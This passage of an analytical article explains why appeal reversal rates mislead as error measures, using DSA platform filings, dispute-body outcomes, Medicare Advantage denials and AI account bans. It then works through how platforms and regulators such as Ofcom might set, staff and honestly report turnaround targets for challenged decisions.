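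The rate was higher in the second half of 2025, the first period for which large platforms had to file their figures in a common format. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the filings and found that platforms wholly or partly reversed 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints they decided, or 39.1%. TikTok received about a third of those complaints, but the rate is still 35.5% without it. The 39.1% excludes another 17.8 million complaints logged by Google Search, which disclosed no outcomes.

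Reversal rates differ widely between services. YouTube reversed its decision in 9.6% of complaints and Snapchat in 11.8%, compared with 67.1% for Amazon, 90.3% for Google Shopping and 93.5% for the online retailer SHEIN. A marketplace can have a high rate without making many mistakes. For example, if it takes down products until sellers send a safety certificate, it may reverse most of the decisions that sellers challenge, even though each was correct when made.

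A reversal rate can also be based on very few decisions. Automattic's *Report Appeals*, which covers the blogging site Tumblr, counts 161 appeals from people whose reports about content had failed. The company approved none, rejected two and classed the other 159 as invalid.

All these figures come from the platforms, whose filings contain errors. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the filings of eight social networks with an EU database to which platforms must submit a record of each moderation decision. It found problems at all eight. YouTube's filing, for instance, listed about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms, but the database held only 170,000. The database does not record complaints, so outsiders cannot use it to check the reversal rates.

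Reversal rates also do not separate automated decisions from human ones. TikTok automated 94.1% of its roughly 104 million removals in the first half of 2026, Social Media Today reported. X labels nearly all its decisions as made without automation, although Trujillo and colleagues found that it acts almost instantly.

The same filings include a separate estimate of error, which is a reason not to read a reversal rate as an error rate. Platforms must report the precision of their automated moderation, meaning the share of automatic removals that were correct. Subtracting that share from 100% gives each platform's own estimate of how often its automatic removals are wrong.

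| Service | Automatic removals that were wrong, by the platform's own estimate | Complaints reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 2.4% | 46.2% |
| Facebook and Instagram | 3–4% | 30–40% |
| Snapchat | 6% | 11.8% |
| YouTube (excluding advertisements) | 13.7% | 9.6% |

On these figures, YouTube makes the most mistakes and reverses the smallest share of complaints. Ranking the platforms by reversal rate gives the opposite order from ranking them by their own error estimates. With so few platforms, this may be a coincidence, and they may not all measure precision in the same way.

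### Losing by default

A user whose complaint fails can go to an out-of-court dispute body, but very few do. Maynard counted 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. The platforms lost 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes that reached a decision. Maynard suggests that the cases that get this far may be stronger, or that platforms may be too ready to uphold their own decisions. Another explanation is that platforms often fail to send the evidence.

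According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for the year to March 2026, the body asks the platform for the disputed content after accepting a case. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the body may make a default decision in the user's favour.

| Outcome | Decisions | Share of all decisions | Share of decisions where reviewers saw the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overturned by default | 7,378 | 72% | – |
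| Overturned after review | 1,714 | 17% | 59% |
| Upheld after review | 1,193 | 12% | 41% |

The platforms lost 88% of these disputes if defaults are counted as losses, and 59% of those in which a reviewer saw the content. A default decision doesn't show that the platform was wrong, because nobody examined what it had done. Deciding against the platform by default is still sensible, because otherwise it could win by ignoring the request.

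Defaults are most common in disputes about suspended accounts, the type closest to Nadia's. Appeals Centre Europe accepted more than 5,000 of these but received the content in fewer than 150. Some platforms said they could not find the post that had triggered the suspension, while others sent only the text of the user's profile. Reviewers overturned about 35% of the suspensions they could examine. That figure may be unrepresentative, because a platform could choose to send evidence mainly when it expects to win.

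The 59% also combines two kinds of dispute. More than 2,100 of the 2,907 reviewed decisions concerned posts that a platform had left up after someone reported them, and reviewers overturned 63% of those. They overturned 52% of the nearly 600 decisions to remove a user's own post, so 52% is the better guide for someone contesting a removal.

Other bodies have the same problem with missing evidence. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings but in 72.1% of those with a substantive legal review, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues. Eder and Russo work for User Rights. Of the cases where User Rights expected the platform to send the restricted content, it had to decide 66% without the necessary information.

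Winning such a dispute may not change anything, because the decisions do not bind platforms. Eder and colleagues report that people who brought disputes to User Rights got what they wanted 69% of the time at TikTok but less than 7% at Meta's platforms. Those figures include cases in which the platform gave way before any decision. They are more informative for users than a reversal rate, which counts a decision in the user's favour as a success even if the platform ignores it.

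### Refusals of medical treatment

American health insurers also reverse most of the refusals that patients challenge. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health-policy research organisation KFF, analyses requests for advance approval of treatment. Insurers fully or partly refused 7.7% of requests (4.1 million). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals. The data covers all refusals, whether or not AI played a part.

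Insurers reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed, but only 11.5% of refusals were appealed, so they reversed about 9% of all refusals. Nobody reconsidered the other 88.5%, and the reversal rate does not show how many of those were wrong. Even if the insurers decided every appeal correctly, the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 9%, if all the unappealed ones were right, to 98%, if they were all wrong.

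Some reversed refusals may not have been mistakes. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document needed to justify the treatment. Once the doctor sends the document, the insurer can approve the treatment, but the patient has still had to wait.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has the newest figures, which cover the largest insurers in 2025. In Medicare Advantage, these insurers refused 12% of non-urgent requests and reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed. The figures don't show that reversals have become rarer since 2024, because they leave out smaller insurers and appeals over urgent requests. Insurers also don't have to publish how many appeals they received.

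Reversal rates were much lower in two other insurance markets than in Medicare Advantage, at 47% in Medicaid plans run by private insurers and 43% in plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace. One possible reason is that Medicare Advantage insurers must automatically send a case to an independent reviewer if they uphold their refusal. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that this encourages insurers to look more closely at the first appeal. If so, the reversal rate partly reflects insurers' concern about the independent review.

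The highest reversal rates are for refused admissions to skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after leaving hospital. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined 19 insurers' decisions in June 2024. The insurers refused 12% of requests. Patients and providers appealed 18% of those refusals and won 95% of the appeals. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed refusals, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

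HHS OIG concluded that some patients had been wrongly refused necessary care, and the result raised reasonable concerns about the refusals that nobody appealed. The share of those that were wrong may be lower than 95%, though, because doctors may have appealed mainly when they had strong evidence.

An insurer that loses an appeal may still make the same decision again. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026) cites the head of a nursing-home chain who had to help residents appeal up to 12 times to continue their stays, and the residents won every time.

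### Banned AI accounts

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes how many accounts it bans and how many bans it overturns. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) covers the first half of 2026, and its *Platform Security* (2025) covers the second half of 2024. *Anthropic Bans Can Hit Teams, APIs, and Billing Separately* quotes the company's figures for the second half of 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals as a share of bans | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
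|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3% | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6% | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5% | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and the success rate of appeals tripled. Anthropic does not explain why. The company may have started to ban more people by mistake, or its reviewers may have become better at spotting mistakes or more willing to give people another chance. An outsider cannot tell from the totals which of these happened, although they call for quite different responses.

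People appealed less than 4% of bans in every period, and the share hardly changed. Some of those who didn't appeal were probably spammers who opened a new account instead. Others may not have known they could appeal, or may have switched to another company's model because that was quicker.

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* gives no reversal rate and leaves the complaint figures to separate data files. The letter covers ChatGPT and says that users may challenge certain moderation decisions under Article 20. This suggests that OpenAI accepts that the article applies to at least some decisions about ChatGPT users.

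### Why challengers are not typical

A reversal rate would estimate the error rate if people challenged decisions at random and reviewers were always right. But people are more likely to challenge a decision when they know it is wrong, have a lot to lose or can get help. This effect, called selection, can hide large differences between systems even when reviewers are always right, as with these two invented platforms.

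| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong decisions challenged | 600 (30%) | 500 (5%) |
| Right decisions challenged | 980 (1%) | 4,500 (5%) |
| Reversal rate | 38% | 10% |

Platform B makes five times as many mistakes as Platform A, but its reversal rate is about a quarter of A's. The people it wrongs may be less likely to know about the complaint system. It also gets more challenges from people who broke the rules but hope for a reversal anyway, which lowers the rate further.

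In 2022, patients and providers appealed 1.5% of the public Medicare scheme's refusals to approve certain medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals, according to KFF. They appealed 19.6% of its refusals of ambulance transport and won 26.3% of those appeals. Equipment refusals had the higher reversal rate, but appeals overturned about 5% of all ambulance refusals and 1% of all equipment refusals. Neither comparison shows which service had more wrong refusals, because most refusals of both kinds were never appealed.

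An organisation that wants to know its error rate has to review a random sample of all its decisions, including the ones nobody challenged.

### The least number of wrong decisions

Reversals do reveal something without a sample, however. In 2026, three Meta employees published a proof in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that reversals set a minimum on the number of wrong decisions, whoever the challengers were. Let

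- D be the number of decisions, such as removals of posts;
- F be the number of those decisions that were wrong by the platform's own standard;
- R be the number that the platform reversed after a challenge;
- ε be the share of those reversals that did not correct a true error, for example because the platform restored a post out of goodwill.

Then

F ≥ (1 − ε)R

Suppose each reversal concerns a different one of the D decisions. If every reversal corrected a true error, there were at least as many wrong decisions as reversals, so F ≥ R. If a share ε of the reversals did not correct an error, the remaining (1 − ε)R still did, so F ≥ (1 − ε)R.

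This inequality holds regardless of who challenges. If many people with good grounds never challenge, R is smaller and the minimum is further below the true figure, but it is still a minimum. The same is true if reviewers reject good challenges. The platform doesn't have to wait for the last challenge, because the reversals so far already set a minimum.

The paper gives an example. A platform has removed one million posts and promised that no more than 3% of the removals would be wrong, which allows 30,000 mistakes. It has reversed 47,000, or 4.7%. It has therefore missed its target unless at least 17,000 of the reversals did not correct true errors. As a share of all reversals, the break-even value is

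ε = 1 − (0.03 × 1,000,000) / 47,000 ≈ 36.2%

To deny the breach, the platform would have to maintain that it was wrong to grant more than a third of its successful appeals, or that it granted them for some other reason. If every reversal corrected a true error, the breach would be apparent after about 64% of the 47,000 reversals. A platform that reversed 20,000 removals would not have shown that it met the target, because there might be another 50,000 wrong removals that nobody challenged.

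The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Every reversal belongs to the group of decisions in question, and the platform counts it once. Reversals of last year's removals do not count towards this year's.
- The reviewer applies the same policy and the same standard of proof to the same evidence as in the original decision.
- A reversal means that the original decision was wrong, except in the share ε.
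- The platform set the target in advance, for this group of decisions, and did not derive it from the outcome of appeals.

Public filings seldom meet all of these. TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions in the second half of 2025, which is 2.8% of the 258.7 million actions that it reported taking on its own initiative under its terms. Its reported precision implies that 2.4% of automatic removals were wrong. These figures may differ because they describe different decisions. Some complaints may concern earlier months, or posts that TikTok declined to remove, and the precision covers only automatic removals. The 2.4% is also an estimate made afterwards, not a target that TikTok set in advance. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* points out that the Digital Services Act never requires platforms to commit to a target, so there is no promised error rate to compare the reversals with.

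The requirement for the same evidence excludes cases like Nadia's. If the platform reopened her account because of location data that the fraud system never used, the reversal would not count, because the decision was correct on the evidence the system had. Defining a wrong decision as one that the true facts did not justify would extend the same proof to her case, provided the new evidence was genuine. But the platform could not then fairly compare the result with an error rate from auditors who had seen only the original record.

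A platform that refuses new evidence meets this requirement easily, but its users are worse off. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's appeals make it hard for users to explain why they disagree or to supply evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denies breaking the law.

For Medicare Advantage, ε might be large because of the missing documents. If every reversal in 2024 corrected a true error, at least 9.3% of refusals were wrong. If a third of the reversals only reflected late paperwork, the minimum falls to 6.2%, or about 250,000 refusals. Even this lower figure is far more useful to a regulator than the 80.7% reversal rate, because it describes all refusals, not just those appealed.

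Anthropic reversed about 0.4% of its bans in the first half of 2026, which sets a much lower minimum for the share that were wrong. Even if the company had granted every appeal, that figure would have been only 3.5%, so appeals could not have revealed an error rate of one in ten. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* recommends reporting such a check as uninformative when it could not have detected a missed target, because otherwise people may mistake the lack of a finding for a clean result.

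The paper proves that when reversals exceed an audit's upper limit on wrongful removals, this is evidence against the audit or the assumptions rather than evidence of poor moderation. Suppose auditors check a random sample and conclude, with 97.5% confidence, that at most 2% of removals were wrong, but the platform has reversed 4.7%. True errors are at least as numerous as genuine reversals, so reversals can exceed the auditors' limit only if true errors do too. If the audit is sound, that happens at most 2.5% of the time, however bad the moderation is. If moderation gets worse, a sound audit will produce a higher limit, and reversals will usually still fall within it.

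The platform controls the reversal count. If it were under pressure to meet its target, it could lower R by rejecting more challenges, without correcting any wrong removals. A regulator that fined platforms for a high minimum would give them a reason to turn people like Nadia away, unless it also tested their reviewers with planted errors. The paper does not test the method on any platform's records, so nobody yet knows how often it would detect a missed target.

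### Who challenges and who does not

A check based on reversals protects people less if they seldom challenge decisions. A system might wrongly close the accounts of many couriers who speak little English, and if none of them complained, reversals would not reflect those errors. It therefore matters who challenges decisions, but the published figures include little information about this.

The Medicare Advantage data gives appeal rates by insurer but not by patients' income or language. In 2024 the share of refusals appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS, according to KFF. Differences in patients' persistence seem unlikely to explain a gap this large. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors may settle disagreements before a formal appeal or be less inclined to help a patient appeal against Kaiser.

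Help with appeals probably matters most to people too ill to fill in forms. HHS OIG found that insurers and their contractors refused 40% of nursing-home residents' requests for skilled nursing care, compared with 11% of other patients' requests. A resident recovering from a stroke may depend on the home's staff to appeal. The chain that won up to 12 appeals for a resident had a financial interest in the outcome, but a patient at home may have nobody with the same motive to help.

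Evidence about language is equally thin. Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes about content in most EU languages, but people must fill in its form in Dutch, English, French, German, Italian, Polish or Spanish. Lithuania, Cyprus and Slovakia are among the five countries with the most eligible disputes per person, even though the form is not available in their official languages. digiQ, a Slovak association that submitted disputes about hate speech, may account for much of Slovakia's high rank. A country can therefore rank highly even if its ordinary users rarely challenge decisions.

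Organisations like digiQ are a large part of this system, and three of them brought more than 1,000 of the disputes in which Appeals Centre Europe saw the content. Reviewers decided in their favour 68% of the time. Their work helps to expose hate speech that platforms have missed, but they know the rules and can choose strong examples, so their results are weak evidence of how an individual with a suspended account would fare.

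Many people don't know that they can take a dispute to an outside body. Appeals Centre Europe called such bodies one of Europe's best-kept secrets in its first report, according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. Platforms must tell users about these bodies but, according to Appeals Centre Europe, have made little progress. In July 2025, a network of dispute bodies asked TikTok to make the information clearer. TikTok replied that it expected to make changes by the end of the year, but did not answer a further letter in December. Platforms pay the fees for these disputes, so they have a reason not to advertise them.

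A platform could investigate unequal access without asking couriers about their income, because it already knows which language each one uses in the app and roughly how much each one earned. Suppose it closed the accounts of 1,000 couriers who use the app in English and 1,000 who use it in Romanian. If 120 of the English users challenged the closure but only 15 of the Romanian users did, the platform should find out whether the Romanian users had understood the closure message.

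## How turnaround targets are set

The law usually sets only the longest time an organisation can take to answer someone who challenges a decision. A platform that aims only to meet the one-month limit will miss it in a busy month. An organisation therefore needs its own, shorter turnaround target, such as answering 95% of challenges within three working days.

Legal phrases such as "timely" are little help in setting a turnaround target. For example, platforms must send their records to the EU's database of moderation decisions "without undue delay". Trujillo and colleagues found that the median delay in the second half of 2025 was practically zero at LinkedIn, about a day at YouTube, 17.6 days at TikTok and 30.9 days at X. Sending a record is much easier than reviewing a case, so these companies are unlikely to agree on what a timely answer to a challenge is.

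### Ofcom's rules for appeals

The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, requires companies to set their own targets. It enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, partly through codes of practice on illegal content that have applied since March 2025. Ofcom's *Online safety regulatory documents* shows that new versions took effect on 30 September 2026 and again in early November.

Under the June consolidated draft of Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), some services should at least monitor their performance against targets for "the time it takes to determine the appeal" and "the accuracy of decision making". They should also have enough resources to "give effect to those targets". These services are the ones with more than 7 million monthly users in the UK, and smaller ones at significant risk of several kinds of illegal harm. Other services need only decide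 appeals "promptly". The law treats a company that follows the codes as complying with its duties. A company may take a different approach if it records how that approach meets those duties.

Ofcom's codes define an "appeal" narrowly, as a user's complaint about a removal, warning, suspension or ban that the service imposed because it considered the user's content illegal. This excludes Nadia, whose dispute is about delivery times. It may also exclude many social network users, because the codes let a service remove suspected illegal content for breaking its own terms, without judging whether the content is illegal. A company that did so could argue that the user's complaint was not an appeal.

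Ofcom is preparing rules for disputes about companies' own terms. Its *Volume 4* (2026), part of a consultation that closed in October, covers the duty of the largest services to remove content and ban users only as their terms allow. There are eleven such services, according to LexBlog's *UK Online Safety Update* (2026). Ofcom proposes that the people who handle complaints should have the expertise and authority to put things right, but no fixed deadline for ordinary complaints. It expects to make final decisions by mid-2027.

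A service could set a target of 60 days and 70% accuracy and still follow the June wording. Companies may need that freedom to suit different kinds of case, but the measure on appeals doesn't require them to publish their targets, so users can't tell whether a service missed them. However, large services, and any at medium or high risk of some illegal harm, should acknowledge each complaint and give an "indicative timeframe" for deciding it.

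### Deciding who should wait least

A turnaround target should depend on how much each day's delay harms the person waiting and whether a later decision can undo that harm. Suspending someone's account can cut them off from friends, photographs and what Appeals Centre Europe calls "a crucial source of income". If Nadia normally earns £300 a week, she loses about £60 each working day. A candidate whose post disappears two days before an election suffers nearly all of the harm by polling day. Back pay could make up for Nadia's lost earnings, but not for losing her flat because she missed the rent.

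Ofcom lists what a service should consider when deciding which appeals to review first: how serious the action against the user was, whether software identified the content as illegal and how often that software is wrong, and the past error rate for that kind of judgement. Together these factors estimate the expected harm, which is the chance that the decision was wrong multiplied by the damage if it was. The list leaves out how quickly the damage grows. On a narrow reading, the candidate's post and a holiday video would have equal priority, because the service took the same action against both. Ofcom's proposals for the largest services partly deal with this by giving journalistic content a faster complaints route.

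A platform cannot work out a separate deadline for every case, so it sorts cases into a few classes. An invented service that hosts both couriers and posts might choose these:

| Case | What waiting does | Can a later answer undo it? | Target for 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's post removed just before an election | Voters don't see it | No | 12 hours |
| Courier's account closed | Costs about £60 per working day | Partly | 3 working days |
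| Personal account suspended | Cuts off friends and photographs | Mostly | 7 working days |
| Holiday video deleted | Very little | Yes | 15 working days |

Even the slowest class has about a week to spare before a one-month limit. The platform needs that week for cases that turn out to be harder than they looked.

Within a class, if each person's loss grows steadily, reviewers can minimise the total cost of waiting by starting with the cases that have the highest daily loss per minute of review. Scheduling theorists call this Smith's rule. Suppose a courier loses £60 a day and her case takes 40 minutes to review, while a market trader loses £30 a day over a missing certificate that takes ten minutes to check. The trader should go first, with a daily loss of £3 per minute of review against the courier's £1.50. With one reviewer working six hours a day and a hundred cases of each kind, taking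 the couriers first would cost the traders about £33,000 in extra waiting, compared with about £17,000 for the couriers if the traders went first.

Nadia's case is slow to review because someone has to compare nineteen deliveries with location data. Under the rule, a steady supply of quicker cases could keep hers at the back of the queue. A turnaround target for her class of case limits how long she can be kept waiting.

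### A percentile and an honest clock

An average can hide the longest waits. If a platform answers 90 challenges in one day each and ten in 30 days each, the average is 3.9 days and the median is one day. Both figures look acceptable even though ten people waited a month. The platform would miss a target of answering 95% within three days but meet a target of 90%, so the choice of percentile matters as much as the number of days.

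Under a percentile target, a case that has already missed the deadline counts the same whether it is answered tomorrow or in six weeks, so a manager who cares about the score will put staff on cases that can still meet the deadline. The platform therefore also needs a maximum response time for every case and a weekly report on the oldest open cases.

The clock should start when the platform receives the challenge. If it starts when a reviewer opens the file, Nadia's form can wait nine days in a sorting queue and two more for an answer, and the platform will record only the last two. The clock should stop when the platform gives a reasoned answer. If the challenge succeeds, the platform should also record when the account works again, because a courier who has been told she is reinstated still can't work until she can log in. Ofcom wants services that reverse a decision to restore the user's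 position "so far as appropriate and possible", which means undoing the action but does not require them to pay for the days lost.

Setting a target in working days makes shifts easier to plan, but it makes the wait look shorter than it is. If Nadia sends her challenge on the Friday evening before a bank holiday, a target of three working days ends on the following Thursday. By then she has lost six days, including a weekend, when many people order food.

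Pausing the clock is sometimes justified. If a reviewer needs a letter from Nadia's phone company that takes a week to arrive, a running clock gives the reviewer a reason to refuse the challenge instead of waiting. The platform could allow one pause per case, only while the challenger is collecting evidence, and publish its turnaround times with and without pauses. It should not pause the clock while it waits for its own fraud team. The legal time limit generally keeps running even when the platform pauses its own clock.

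### Pairing speed with accuracy

A time target on its own gives reviewers an incentive to uphold decisions quickly rather than review them carefully. For first decisions about content, Ofcom tells services to balance speed against accuracy. For appeals, it simply requires a time target and an accuracy target, and leaves each service to define accuracy.

One way to measure it is to have an experienced reviewer decide a random sample of settled challenges again without seeing the first answer. The platform should count honest couriers kept out separately from cheats let back in, since a single accuracy figure can improve while honest couriers do worse. The sample also has to be large enough. If reviewers were right in 90% of 200 cases, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way:

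1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 0.042

A monthly check of this size would reveal a fall from 95% to 85%, but not a fall from 91% to 89%.

Separate targets for speed and accuracy still let a manager take credit for meeting one while excusing a failure to meet the other. The platform could instead count a challenge as a success only if the answer was both on time and correct. If 95% of answers are on time and 90% are correct, and the two are independent, the combined score is 85.5%. A reviewer who rushed to meet more deadlines would probably make more mistakes, and the combined score would show whether the gain in speed outweighed the loss in accuracy.

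### How many reviewers a target needs

The simplest check on a target is Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961:

average number of open cases = cases answered per day × average wait in days

If a platform has 1,000 open challenges and answers 100 a day, the average wait is ten days, so a manager who promises three days is mistaken. This calculation, known as Little's law, holds whatever order the reviewers work in and however long individual cases take. It assumes that, over a long enough period, challenges arrive about as fast as people answer them and every case eventually leaves the queue. If 110 arrive each day and staff answer 100, the wait grows by a day every ten days.

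Little's law gives only the average, and a percentile target needs a model of how waits vary. In the simplest one, a single reviewer can do an average of μ cases a day and λ challenges arrive. The chance that someone waits longer than t days, including the review itself, is e^(−(μ − λ)t). Setting this to 5% gives

time within which 95% get an answer = ln 20 / (μ − λ) ≈ 3 / (μ − λ)

A reviewer who works on challenges for six hours a day, at an average of 40 minutes each, can do nine.

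| Challenges per day | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait, in working days | 95% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 67% | 0.3 | 1 day |
| 8 | 89% | 1 | 3 days |
| 8.5 | 94% | 2 | 6 days |
| 8.9 | 99% | 10 | 30 days |

Raising a reviewer's load from eight challenges a day to eight and a half adds about 6% to the work but doubles the wait, because a reviewer with little spare time takes a long time to clear the backlog from a bad morning. Idle time keeps the queue short, though a manager who sees a reviewer idle for a tenth of the day may want to assign them more cases.

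The model assumes that challenges arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate. It also assumes that review times vary widely (following an exponential distribution), that one reviewer takes cases in order of arrival, and that nobody gives up. Real review times may vary less. If every review took exactly 40 minutes, the average wait before a review began would halve. But real challenges often arrive in bursts, which makes waits longer.

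The formula also shows why a time target can reduce accuracy. Suppose the reviewer cuts the average review from 40 minutes to 30 and can now do 12 a day. If eight cases arrive each day, 95% of people get an answer within three-quarters of a day instead of three days. Cutting the review time by a quarter shortens the wait by three-quarters, but the reviewer might have used those ten minutes to open Nadia's location data.

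Reviewers who share a queue answer challenges sooner. Two reviewers with separate queues of eight challenges a day each keep people waiting an average of one day. If they share a single queue of 16 a day, the average falls to 0.53 days, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. This is a reason to have one team that takes urgent cases first instead of a separate team for each class. For the same reason, a platform with one Romanian-speaking reviewer and twenty English-speaking ones will answer Romanian speakers more slowly, even if every reviewer has the same caseload. Ofcom wants services to take their users' languages into account when they staff content moderation.

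### When a bad update fills the queue

The least realistic of these assumptions is that challenges arrive at a steady rate, because a new version of a fraud model applies to everyone as soon as the platform installs it. Suppose an app has 200,000 couriers, and an update wrongly flags an extra 0.5% of them on its first night, closing 1,000 more accounts than usual. If half of those couriers object, 500 extra challenges arrive within a few days.

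A model can start making mistakes without having changed. If a new phone operating system sends location data less often, honest couriers may suddenly look as if they are standing still. Whether the model or its data changed, the mistakes share a cause, so they occur around the same time.

Twelve reviewers who each handle nine cases can review 108 challenges a day. If 100 new challenges arrive on a normal day, the reviewers have time for only eight from the backlog.

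| Reviewers | Cases they can handle per day | Left over for the backlog | Working days to clear 500 extra cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 108 | 8 | About 62 |
| 13 | 117 | 17 | About 29 |
| 14 | 126 | 26 | About 19 |
| 20 | 180 | 80 | About 6 |

Adding two reviewers, an increase of one sixth, cuts the recovery time from three months to one. They need to be already available or quick to train, because someone hired in the second week may not be much use until the eighth.

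How long each person waits during the 62-day recovery depends on the order in which reviewers take cases. If they take cases in the order they arrive, the next person to challenge a decision waits just under five extra working days (500 / 108), and later challengers wait less. If the platform sets the 500 aside and turns to them only when normal work is finished, the last of them waits 62 days. Either way, the extra waiting adds up to about 15,600 working days with 12 reviewers and 4,800 with 14. If a fifth of the people waiting are honest couriers who each lose £60 a day, the surge costs them about £187,000 with 12 reviewers and £58,000 with 14. After a faulty update, the honest share would probably be higher.

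Rather than review all 500 by hand, the platform would do better to go back to the old model, run it on the 1,000 accounts and reopen any it would have left open. Ofcom's codes take a similar approach to content. A service that finds a pattern of mistaken removals should correct its guidance to moderators if necessary and, where possible, stop its software from taking the same content down again.

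Noticing the fault early would be better still. If challenges arrive at random and average 100 a day, more than 130 should arrive on only about one day in several hundred, so 131 is a sensible threshold for an alarm. The platform could also release the update to 5% of couriers first. That group normally sends about five challenges a day, so 25 extra over a few days would be easy to notice.

Outside events can also cause surges. After a Champions League match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, one organisation sent Appeals Centre Europe hundreds of disputes about racist posts on Instagram. Ofcom tells services to allow for such events when they staff moderation, but does not repeat this in its measure on appeals. Trujillo and colleagues found an unusually large two-day spike in YouTube's records of moderation decisions in November 2025. YouTube kept sending its records about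 a day after each decision, so the spike probably reflects a burst of decisions rather than late reporting.

Some increases in appeals never go away. Appeals to Anthropic rose from about 280 a day to 2,200 in the first half of 2026, more than any sensible margin of spare staff would cover. The company would have to hire, automate or ban fewer people by mistake.

Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026), a statement of 16 November, recommends that certain services detect more illegal content automatically, penalise UK users who share it and ban those who share child sexual abuse material. Parliament still has to approve the measures. If it does, British platforms will probably receive more appeals too. These will be appeals in Ofcom's narrow sense, because the penalties depend on the content being illegal.

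### How long people actually wait

Appeals Centre Europe took an average of 65 days to decide the disputes it settled in the year to March 2026, with a range from two weeks to three months. That average is within the 90 days the law normally allows. Over 65 days, someone who loses £300 a week would lose about £2,800. The wait comes on top of the time the platform took to handle the user's first complaint.

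More reviewers would not have removed all of the delay, because 72% of decisions were default decisions, each made after a 30-day wait for the platform's evidence. If the body had paused its clock during that wait, its average would have fallen to about 43 days, but no one would have received an answer sooner.

Little's law gives a rough check on the 65 days. The body made 10,285 decisions in the year, or about 28 a day, and 28 × 65 gives an average of roughly 1,800 open disputes. It had accepted about 12,400 disputes, so some 2,100 were still open at the end of March. The two figures are reasonably consistent given how fast the queue was growing, with nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in the previous April.

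The average probably understates how long a new applicant could expect to wait at the time, because the queue was growing. It covers only decided disputes, and even the quickest decisions take two weeks, so it can include hardly any of the people who applied in March, the busiest month. A fairer method is to follow everyone who applied in a given month until they all have an answer, although the result arrives months late. The body says it has since taken steps to speed up.

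Platforms report their times differently. The Digital Services Act requires them to publish the median time they take to decide complaints. Automattic, for example, reports Tumblr's median in hours. A median in hours and an average of 65 days don't show that platforms are hundreds of times faster, because a median doesn't reflect how long the slowest cases take. Suppose a platform decides 60 of every 100 complaints in under a minute, with a moderator glancing at what the software suggests, and spends 20 days on each of the other 40. Its median is under a minute, but its average is eight days. The slow 40 are likely to be complicated cases, like Nadia's.

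The median also leaves out people who never got a decision. Trujillo and colleagues note that platforms' filings have a separate category for complaints that ended without one, for example because the user withdrew. Someone who withdraws after five weeks without a reply therefore doesn't raise the median. Users would learn much more if platforms published the 95th percentile and the number of unanswered complaints, and platforms must already have the data.

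### Meeting a target without answering sooner

A platform can improve its turnaround figures without answering anyone sooner. For example, it might promise to answer couriers within three days and manage this for 70 out of 100. If it asks ten of the remaining 30 for another document on the third day and pauses the clock, it can count them as on time, which raises its rate to 80%. If it then closes ten more cases as incomplete and leaves them out of the figures, it has met the target in 80 of 90 cases, or 89%. Moving the last ten to a class with a slower target lets it report 100%, although all 30 people are still waiting.

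Targets have had such effects elsewhere. When English hospitals had to deal with nearly all emergency patients within four hours, many patients left the emergency department in the last minutes before the limit. Some also waited in ambulances outside, because the four hours began only when they entered.

Each of these steps can be legitimate. Couriers sometimes send incomplete forms, and some cases turn out to belong in another class. Appeals Centre Europe sometimes reclassifies disputes as eligible or ineligible after discussing them with platforms, which is why some of its monthly totals differ from those in its previous report. Automattic classed 19% of appeals by Tumblr users as duplicates, which is plausible, since people who hear nothing tend to write again. But such labels can affect the results a good deal. If a platform met its target for 80% of genuine challenges, but 19% of all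 the appeals it counted were duplicates closed in seconds, it would report 84%.

Outsiders therefore need to know what happened to the cases that dropped out. A platform could count a repeated or reopened challenge as part of the original one, with the original start date, so that it gains nothing by closing a case early. It could report how many challenges it closed without a decision, and have someone outside the review team check a sample of them. It could also publish the total time from first message to final answer, including any pauses and regardless of changes of class. Ofcom already bars services from disregarding appeals as "manifestly unfounded", though they may disregard some other complaints on that ground.

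### Letting people work while they wait

Speed matters less if waiting does less harm. If the platform granted Nadia interim relief, a three-week review would do her little harm. The law does not give her that relief automatically, but a platform could offer it.

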